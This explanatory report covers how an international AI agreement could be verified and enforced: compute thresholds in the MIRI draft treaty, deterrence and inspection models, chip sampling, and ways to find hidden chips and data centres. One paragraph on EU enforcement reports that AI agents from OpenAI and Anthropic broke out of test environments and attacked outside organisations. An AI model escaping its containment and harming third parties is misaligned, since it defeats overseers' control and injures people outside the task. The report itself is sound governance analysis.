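# Enforcing international AI agreements: the capacity required and what automation changes

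## What enforcing an international AI agreement involves

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments between states about how they and the companies on their territory may develop or use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from modest ones, under which governments would warn each other of serious accidents, to ambitious ones that would forbid anyone to train AI systems above a fixed size. As of December 2026, no ambitious agreement is in force, so any study of how to enforce one has to rely on draft treaties, technical studies, existing export controls on AI chips, and the record of nuclear and chemical arms control.

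A regime, meaning the rules together with the bodies that apply them, needs both verification and enforcement. Verification is gathering and checking evidence on whether an actor keeps the rules. Enforcement is making a violator stop, or making it lose more than it gains from the violation. Rules, verification and enforcement each limit the others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose drafters did not ban underground nuclear tests because such tests were hard to detect. A regime with excellent verification but no means of acting on it can only document violations. Enforcement capacity is everything that both tasks require, including people, money, technology, legal powers and armed force.

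### The enforcement chain

Stopping a violation takes five steps: detecting it, attributing it to an actor, deciding whether it breaks the rules and what to do about it, responding, and confirming that it has ended.

Suppose a satellite picks up unexplained heat from a warehouse. Detection is complete only when analysts know that the building holds AI chips and that the chips are doing forbidden work. Analysts then have to establish whether the operator is the government, a company acting without the government's knowledge, or a foreign customer renting the machines over the internet. A body with recognised authority has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. The response might be a demand for closer monitoring, sanctions or, in the extreme case, sabotage. The easiest step to neglect is confirming that the project has stopped. Its owner can copy a trained AI model, which is a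 file, and can move the project to another building. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, describes a draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI that requires states acting against a project to stop once the project stops. Those states therefore need a way to tell whether it has.

Spending on one step achieves little if another is missing, which affects how much automation can save. Automated monitoring, in which machines collect compliance data and do the first analysis with nobody present, mostly helps with detecting and confirming violations. Attribution depends more on intelligence work, and the decision about how to respond is political. Automated enforcement would change the order of the steps. A chip that blocks forbidden jobs responds before anyone has considered the particular case, so the decision is made earlier, by the people who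 set the condition for blocking.

### Who enforces, and against whom

A broad treaty includes most of the world's states on similar terms. Its advantage is that inspectors can work in most countries, since every member opens its territory to inspection. However, it takes a long time to negotiate and never includes quite every state. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same.

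A small coalition led by the United States and China gives up broad membership for speed and influence. The case for it is that the leading AI developers are in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to bring in everyone else or hold them back. Both a broad treaty and a coalition are multilateral regimes, in which states keep their own forces and agencies and enforce the rules jointly.

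A unified authority would be a single body above states with its own power to monitor and coerce. It could act without persuading its members each time, but it would need its own inspectors, intelligence and ultimately arms, which a multilateral regime borrows from states. States would also need some way to restrain it.

The capacity a regime needs depends at least as much on the target:

- A party that cheats covertly goes on claiming to comply, so most of the effort goes into finding the breach, through intelligence, inspections and informants.
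- A party that breaks out openly needs no finding, but the others must bring enough pressure or force to bear within its breakout time, the interval between starting the forbidden project and reaching the forbidden capability.
- A state that never joined owes inspectors nothing, which leaves outsiders to watch it from a distance, deny it chips and raise the price of staying out.
- A non-state group has no seat at any negotiation and little foreign trade to sanction, so the work falls to the police of whatever country it operates in, and those police may be unwilling or weak.

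Good verification therefore solves only part of the problem. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those measures fail, disrupting the offending project.

### Why most proposals regulate chips

Proposals for international AI agreements have settled on controlling a physical input, the specialised chips on which developers train large models. A treaty would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new system's capabilities before it is trained, and by then a dangerous system may already exist. Software is also hard to count or lock up.

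Several features make these chips practical to regulate. They differ enough from ordinary computer parts that an inspector can recognise a large installation. They are expensive, and frontier development (work on the most capable models) takes thousands of them. They use so much electricity that the biggest data centres are hard to hide. Their supply chain also depends on very few firms. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them using machines that only ASML makes. The supply of high-bandwidth memory for the chips is another bottleneck. A regime that monitors the few plants involved can count new chips as they are made, which is much easier than searching for them afterwards. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for.

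Two units recur in the proposals. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity, or how fast hardware can compute, equal to that of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues rate this chip at 990 trillion operations per second in a standard number format. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

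Computation is an imperfect measure of how dangerous an AI system is, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A fixed cap would therefore allow increasingly capable systems, and the smallest chip cluster that needs monitoring would shrink at the same rate. A single invention can exceed this trend. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, which is probably its most contentious provision. Even with that restriction, chip-based enforcement would fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with little hardware.

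### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI, a research institute that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the draft in November 2025. The proposal is demanding, and it states that the political will for it does not exist. It is useful for studying enforcement because it specifies numbers, deadlines and named bodies.

| What an actor wants to do | Rule in the draft |
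| --- | --- |
| Train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Train with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Train with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further train an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Run a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban applies to training models of a kind already in wide use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. The threshold is deliberately low, to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a training run just under the threshold in late 2026 would achieve about as much as a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's a year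 earlier, so much of that margin may already be gone.

The cluster limit follows from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, just inside the limit, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist spends. However, about 390 chips could complete a forbidden run in a month, and they would cost roughly $12 million at 2025 prices. A state or a rich company could easily afford a cluster of that size, which would be far smaller than the data centres that are easy to find by satellite.

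Parties would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. For a training run in the monitored band, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and could begin only once both American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved the run in writing. The draft allows for exemptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars.

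Two bodies would govern the agreement. The Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members. It sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) and makes every new decision by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, verifies their use and reviews research day to day. Its Director-General serves a four-year term and may change the thresholds immediately where delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto the technical body's actions. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services for verification, since neither is likely to trust a shared body completely.

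The draft agreement would create a small coalition meant to grow into a broad treaty. Its consensus rule would make it acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but is an obvious weakness if one of them is the suspect. The draft has a procedure for disputes and allows targeted cyber or military action as a last resort. Taiwan needs its own arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as an ordinary party. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling this on Taiwan's nuclear status. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

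### What binds anyone at the end of 2026

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing to a binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. If it takes effect, a conference of the parties would interpret the text and follow its implementation, but it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

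The EU has the strongest enforcement powers now in force, under its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

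In October the Commission took up a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents broke out of test environments during the summer and attacked outside organisations, and the Commission asked both companies for details. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings would open in December 2026 or January 2027, though officially the Commission had sent only requests for information. The Commission has leverage over American companies because they want European customers. However, its powers under the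 Act apply to providers, not governments, and would do little against a state laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government's foreign-investment committee criticized the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt internal controls and audits, so nobody could prove that they had broken it.

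The position has since hardened somewhat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though nothing in the accord would compel a company that missed the date. It also counts three serious bills before Congress that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. Some states have gone further. Tam's *United States* lists a California act, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a New York act that takes effect in January 2027.

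The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have so far only talked about cooperating on AI. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start.

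This is a shift for a president who had resisted guardrails, but an early one. MIRI outlines a path to a treaty in which secure channels between officials come in the second stage, before any negotiation over limits on training. The US and China also still compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

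## How much detection and punishment is enough

No inspectorate will find every violation of an AI agreement, but it may not need to. A government or company has a reason to comply if it expects to lose more from cheating than it would gain, even if it might escape punishment. How good detection must be therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on whether there is still time to impose it.

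### The deterrence condition

Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, S the penalty that a violator pays if inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pS. A self-interested actor complies when this is less than zero, which means when

p > G / (G + S)

If the penalty is four times the gain, inspectors need more than a 20% chance of catching the violator. If it is only a ninth of the gain, they need more than a 90% chance. A regime can therefore make up for weak sanctions with very good inspection, but it needs heavy sanctions if its inspection is poor.

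The formula assumes that a violator forfeits its gain when it is caught. If it keeps the gain and only pays the penalty, p has to exceed G/S instead. The fourfold penalty then requires a 25% chance of detection, and the small penalty deters nobody, even if detection is certain, because it is smaller than the gain. Forcing a violator to delete a forbidden model can therefore matter more than the size of the fine.

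Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), a study of why states keep treaties, raises the same objection to the economists' rule that a regime should spend on enforcement until the last unit of enforcement costs as much as it is worth. For AI, G is especially uncertain because it includes whatever a government fears its rival would gain by cheating first. The condition is still useful for working out whether a change would make cheating more or less attractive.

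Inspectors also make choices, and game theorists model the two sides together as an inspection game. In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to carry out an inspection that costs c, and the other side decides whether to cheat, without either seeing the other's choice first. An inspection always finds any violation, which averts harm worth D. If the inspector always came, nobody would cheat and the inspections would waste money, but if it never came, the other side could cheat without risk. In the stable outcome, both sides act at random. The inspector comes with probability G/(G + S), where G is the other side's gain from undetected cheating and S is its loss if caught, and the other side cheats with probability c/D.

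In this model, a heavier penalty lets the inspector visit less often but does not change the rate of cheating. Cheaper inspections reduce cheating, which is a reason to expect automated monitoring to help. If machines halve the inspection cost c, cheating also halves, provided that false alarms do not cancel the savings. An inspectorate that can commit in advance does better still. If the treaty fixes and funds random inspections at a rate slightly above G/(G + S), a state can expect to lose by cheating.

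### When punishment would come too late

All of this presupposes that the other parties can still punish the violator once they discover what it has done. With advanced AI they may not be able to. A state that completed a system far more capable than anyone else's might use it to fend off sanctions, sabotage or attack. Discovery after that point costs the violator nothing, however large a penalty the treaty threatens. Scher and colleagues worry more about a system that its own makers cannot control, in which case there may be nobody left to punish. In both cases the only thing that works is stopping the project before it succeeds, and so the regime has to meet a time condition:

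time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

American arms controllers have used a similar standard. In 1977 Congress required that arms agreements allow "adequate verification". Chayes and Chayes report that Carter administration officials took this to mean spotting significant evasions early enough to respond effectively.

The table below shows how long clusters of various sizes need to complete two amounts of computation. The middle column, from the MIRI draft, gives the time to reach the draft's ban threshold. The right-hand column applies the same arithmetic to a run a thousand times larger, as an illustration.

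| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold of 10^24 FLOP far below the capability they fear, because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Crossing it is a violation and a warning, but the violator would normally still be far from that capability. If the threshold were the point of breakout, the time condition could not realistically be met for any large data centre, since one with 100,000 chips passes 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

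Suppose the dangerous level were 10^27 FLOP, and the other parties needed 60 days to find a hidden project, 30 to decide what to do and 30 to disable it. They would stop a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips with years to spare. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the dangerous level in 117 days, three days before they could disable it. If a government openly expelled inspectors from a data centre of that size, the others would not have to search for it and would need only 60 of the 117 days. In this example, open defiance is easier to stop than a covert violation on the same scale, as long as governments decide quickly and have the means to act.

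A more drastic way to lengthen breakout time is to decommission the world's AI chips and the plants that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI. Their draft therefore accepts a short breakout time and relies on strong verification and the political will to act on the findings.

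### Better algorithms shrink the target

The table does not account for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a regime that has to watch for clusters of 1,000 chips today must watch for clusters of 333 in one year, 111 in two, 37 in three and 12 in four. The last figure is below the draft's 16-chip limit for undeclared clusters. Alternatively, a violator that keeps its 1,000 chips can finish the same work in a third of the time after one year and a ninth of the time after two.

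The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the necessary training computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to more than sixfold. The paper also gives a newer estimate of 3.22-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It is mildly reassuring that the two estimates are close, though the newer one tracks the price of running a model rather than the computation needed to train it.

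*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a much higher figure, based on how models' estimated capabilities relate to their training computation and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year. For models with the best algorithms of their time, the rate is about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
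| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 study) | 1,000 chips | 556 | 309 | 171 |
| 3-fold (MIRI draft) | 1,000 chips | 333 | 111 | 37 |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone*, central) | 1,000 chips | 167 | 28 | 5 |
| 9-fold (*A Rosetta Stone*, best algorithms) | 1,000 chips | 111 | 12 | 1 |

The disagreement greatly affects how long an agreement could last. After three years, inspectors would be looking for equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard if the rate is sixfold a year, but still for sizeable installations if it is 1.8-fold.

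Small clusters may gain less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that progress depends heavily on the scale of training. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated. This would help a regime if it held for hidden clusters, but 16 H100s can perform 10^16 operations in less than a second. No inspector would look for runs that small, and the result may not carry over to runs a million or more times larger.

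The same work attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scales (on a logarithmic measure) to a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. If progress comes mostly in jumps, the smooth decline in the table is misleading. Thresholds might need little change for years and then become obsolete within months. Scher and colleagues point out that a steady threefold rate would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a major invention might give very little. Thresholds also can't be lowered indefinitely to keep up, because they would eventually reach consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think should not be monitored and doubt could be.

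### How many chips to check

Random sampling makes it possible to police a large number of chips without looking at each one. If a share f of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors check n chips at random, they find at least one offender with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1%, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection, whether the fleet has 100,000 chips or ten million. Under the deterrence condition, weaker sanctions require more checks. At the same f, a penalty of four times the gain requires a 20% chance of detection, which takes 23 checks, while a penalty of a ninth of the gain requires a 90% chance, which takes 230.

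However, a violator needs the same number of chips whatever the fleet's size, so a forbidden run is harder to find in a bigger fleet. About 390 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a month. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors need around 770 checks in a fleet of 100,000 chips and about 77,000 in a fleet of ten million.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, proposes a verification scheme based on this principle. Firmware on each chip would save a record of the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Each record contains part of the model in training, and the chip keeps a short digital fingerprint of the record. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, or have them brought to a neutral site.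 They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and ask the developer to show which run produced each fingerprint, and a single incriminating fingerprint is enough to expose a whole run.

The number of checks needed in each inspection period is

n ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − fq)] × (t / T)

Here p is the desired chance of detection and f is the share of the fleet that the run occupies. The term q is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint during the inspection period, which is 95% for monthly inspections. The last factor is the length of the inspection period, t, divided by the length of the run, T, since a long run faces several rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves a violator's chances of evasion by less than 5%, because each chip then faces more rounds.

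To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need 771 checks a year in a fleet of 100,000 H100s and 77,200 in a fleet of ten million. Shavit also estimated that a worldwide fleet of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same formula, catching smaller runs, at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, would take about ten times as many people. Faster chips and better algorithms raise the number further. The 90% guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because fingerprints saved before a run crosses the limit prove nothing.

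The scheme rests on several assumptions:

- Inspectors know who owns every chip. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation in 2023, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to trace.
- An owner cannot disable the logging without leaving physical marks that an inspector would notice.
- Inspectors can tell a genuine training transcript from a forged one without seeing the developer's secrets, which Shavit treats as an open research problem.
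- The violator is a "covert adversary", one that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. A refusal to cooperate counts as a sign of guilt, but sampling does nothing to stop a state that refuses openly.

The guarantee covers only the chips that the owner submits to monitoring. Sampling cannot find an unregistered cluster, however many checks inspectors make. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. A government could also make several companies each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single fleet, which is practical only for the largest runs.

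### Do treaties need enforcement at all?

Chayes and Chayes think the deterrence condition, which assumes that a state will cheat whenever it expects to gain, is a poor guide to how states usually behave. They assume instead that governments tend to keep their treaties, because reconsidering every obligation takes scarce staff time, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials are used to following binding rules. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite statistically.

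Scholars whom critics call the managerial school argue that deliberate defiance is rare, and that most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They therefore put clearer rules, assistance and openness ahead of punishment. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, which sanctions would not have provided.

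In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that the good record is misleading because states choose what to sign. A school orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it also plays easier pieces. The important measure is an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each side can answer a breach with two periods of retaliation. Even endless retaliation can support a cut of only about 37%.

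Arms control gives Downs and colleagues some support. The SALT agreements of the 1970s did little to change American and Soviet plans for nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. The START treaty is harder for them to explain, since it cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% without any provision for punishment. They suggest it was shallower than it looks, because the Soviet system that would have kept building was gone. This may be right, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any deep treaty that holds without enforcement.

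Both sides cite the successful campaign to stop oil tankers from discharging oil at sea. Limits on discharges began in 1954 and mostly failed, with ships releasing from three to over thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 the maritime regulator instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance was close to 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention. A rule that every AI chip must carry logging firmware would also be easy to check, but other states would have no equivalent of detention to use against a state that already has its own chips and data centres.

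How much detection and punishment an AI agreement needs depends on what it requires of its members. A channel for reporting incidents or an exchange of testing methods requires little, so the managerial tools should be enough. A ban on frontier training is about as deep as an agreement can get, because the leading countries would have to give up something they are racing to build. The argument of Downs and colleagues applies fully to such a ban.

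The managerial school's approach would still suit some breaches of such a ban. Some would be honest, such as a dispute over how to count the computation in a training run, or a small state lacking the staff to finish its chip register in 120 days. Treating these as cheating would use up goodwill and inspectors' time. Chayes and Chayes also think a regime should tolerate some violations, even of security treaties. The United States tolerated an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years, while pressing for its removal, because the radar did not upset the basic bargain against missile defences. A training run slightly over 10^24 FLOP might deserve similar patience as long as the threshold stays far below the point of real danger, but a run heading for breakout would not leave years for diplomacy.

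Downs and colleagues suggest that one way to keep an agreement deep is to admit only states that will seldom need to break it, so that members can set and enforce stricter rules. This works for trade, where outsiders mostly just miss the benefits, but less well for a halt on AI, where they can still build the system that the members have given up.

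## Finding undeclared chips and hidden data centres

Random sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about, so a regime also has to find undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of chip limits into controlling newly made chips, watching chips in declared facilities, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds are lowered. New chips come from a handful of plants, and inspectors can reach declared chips, but a smaller hidden site gives off weaker signals and more innocent buildings resemble it.

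Public sources give a rough idea of how large the search would be. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has identified the buildings that hold only 15% of them, though it looked only for large, visible facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and it attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of similar size, which had inflated its total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

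The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of the smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents, that each search method can find. The ratings are not based on tests.

| Method | Very useful to a country's own authorities down to | Very useful to other countries down to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity data | Only partly useful | 10,000 |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 | 16 |
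| Mandatory reporting | 16 | 16 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 | Only partly useful |
| Whistleblowers | Only partly useful | 16 |
| Stings | 16 (no use above 100) | No use |
| Physical inspections | 100 | 100 |

### Satellite images and electricity data

Any country with satellites, or the money to buy commercial images, can search another's territory without permission. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water chillers to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this equipment is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smaller data centres are harder to spot because a site with 1,000 chips can use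 the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a detection limit at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from one open project, Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better. The classifier's results suggest that software could do much of the first sweep and leave analysts to follow up on what it flags. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but these still show only the outside of a building, and a government can close its airspace to them.

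A violator could also hide the chips underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The sea would disperse its heat so well that thermal imaging would probably fail except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be harder to hide because only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cable, and they carry transponders that make them trackable.

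Repairs are another obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix network faults by hand. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think a violator is more likely to build underground or disguise the site as industry. Digging is visible from above, but fitting out an existing factory may leave its outside almost unchanged.

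Electricity data can expose some sites that images miss. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Analysts would look for this pattern in utilities' records and then send someone to the address. The list of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts is manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts their number worldwide at 335 to 1,325, though it probably missed some in China. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads and would lengthen the list. A site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, would be among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

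Scher and colleagues rate electricity data as very useful to other countries, partly because governments can share it more readily than other intelligence. This seems too generous for the hardest case, a cheating government, which may control the utilities that supply the data and could also run the site on its own generators. Outsiders could still check the very largest sites independently, because those sites need transmission lines that show up in satellite images.

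### Sales records and declarations

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for buildings. Few companies make the chips, so there are records of who bought them, whereas a hidden building may leave no public trace. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so no single building needs to be very large.

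The search for undeclared chips starts with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities compare these records with the clusters that owners have declared and ask about any chips that are unaccounted for. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales records. Even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point, as Scher and colleagues argue. Data centres also need many other specialised components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of the firms that supply them.

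Smuggling leaves a gap in the records of where chips go. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A state that makes its own chips can hide them more easily, by ordering the manufacturer to falsify its accounts. To detect this, outsiders would need inspectors in the chip plants, and even they could not count chips made before they arrived.

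Under mandatory reporting, anyone who owns a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to declare it to the national authority. Honest owners will mostly comply, and governments can persuade some reluctant ones with money. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs and hides them. A violator would not report, but the duty still helps inspectors, because an unregistered cluster of that size is itself a breach and they do not have to prove what its owner was using it for.

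### Interviews, whistleblowers and stings

Investigators can look for a hidden data centre through the people needed to build and run it, even when the building's exterior shows no sign of its purpose. They can question electricians, cooling technicians, equipment sellers and AI researchers, or notice when several well-known researchers change jobs at once. The country's own police are best placed to do this because they can compel answers and check one account against another. If the government itself is the violator, foreign inspectors may get only interviews it arranges, and spies have to recruit sources secretly. A small site is harder to find this way because fewer people work there.

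Whistleblowers matter most in that situation, because they can tell foreigners what their own government is hiding. Even a carefully compartmentalised state project would probably need many staff. Scher and colleagues also expect that states would sign such an agreement only if worry about AI were widespread, which would make some insiders willing to talk. They suggest that national leaders should describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

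Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. A government's promise of protection means little if that government is running the secret project. An engineer there would need a way to contact people abroad without being traced, and probably a safe country to move to with their family. Other members of the agreement could offer both without the violator's consent. But a rival or a disgruntled employee could send inspectors to the wrong place with a false report.

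Stings work on a much smaller scale. Police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, or infiltrate a smuggling ring, to catch people assembling clusters of up to about 100 chips. They can also watch repair shops, whose owners might collect discarded chips. These operations are of little use against another state, which would regard a foreign police sting on its territory as a violation of its sovereignty.

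### National intelligence and challenge inspections

The MIRI draft leaves most intelligence gathering to states. Its Coalition Technical Body has no intelligence service and relies on governments to share what they learn from spies and from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. One reason for this arrangement is distrust between the United States and China. A joint service would also have to reveal its sources to officials from the countries it was watching, and it would need years to build the capabilities that large states already have.

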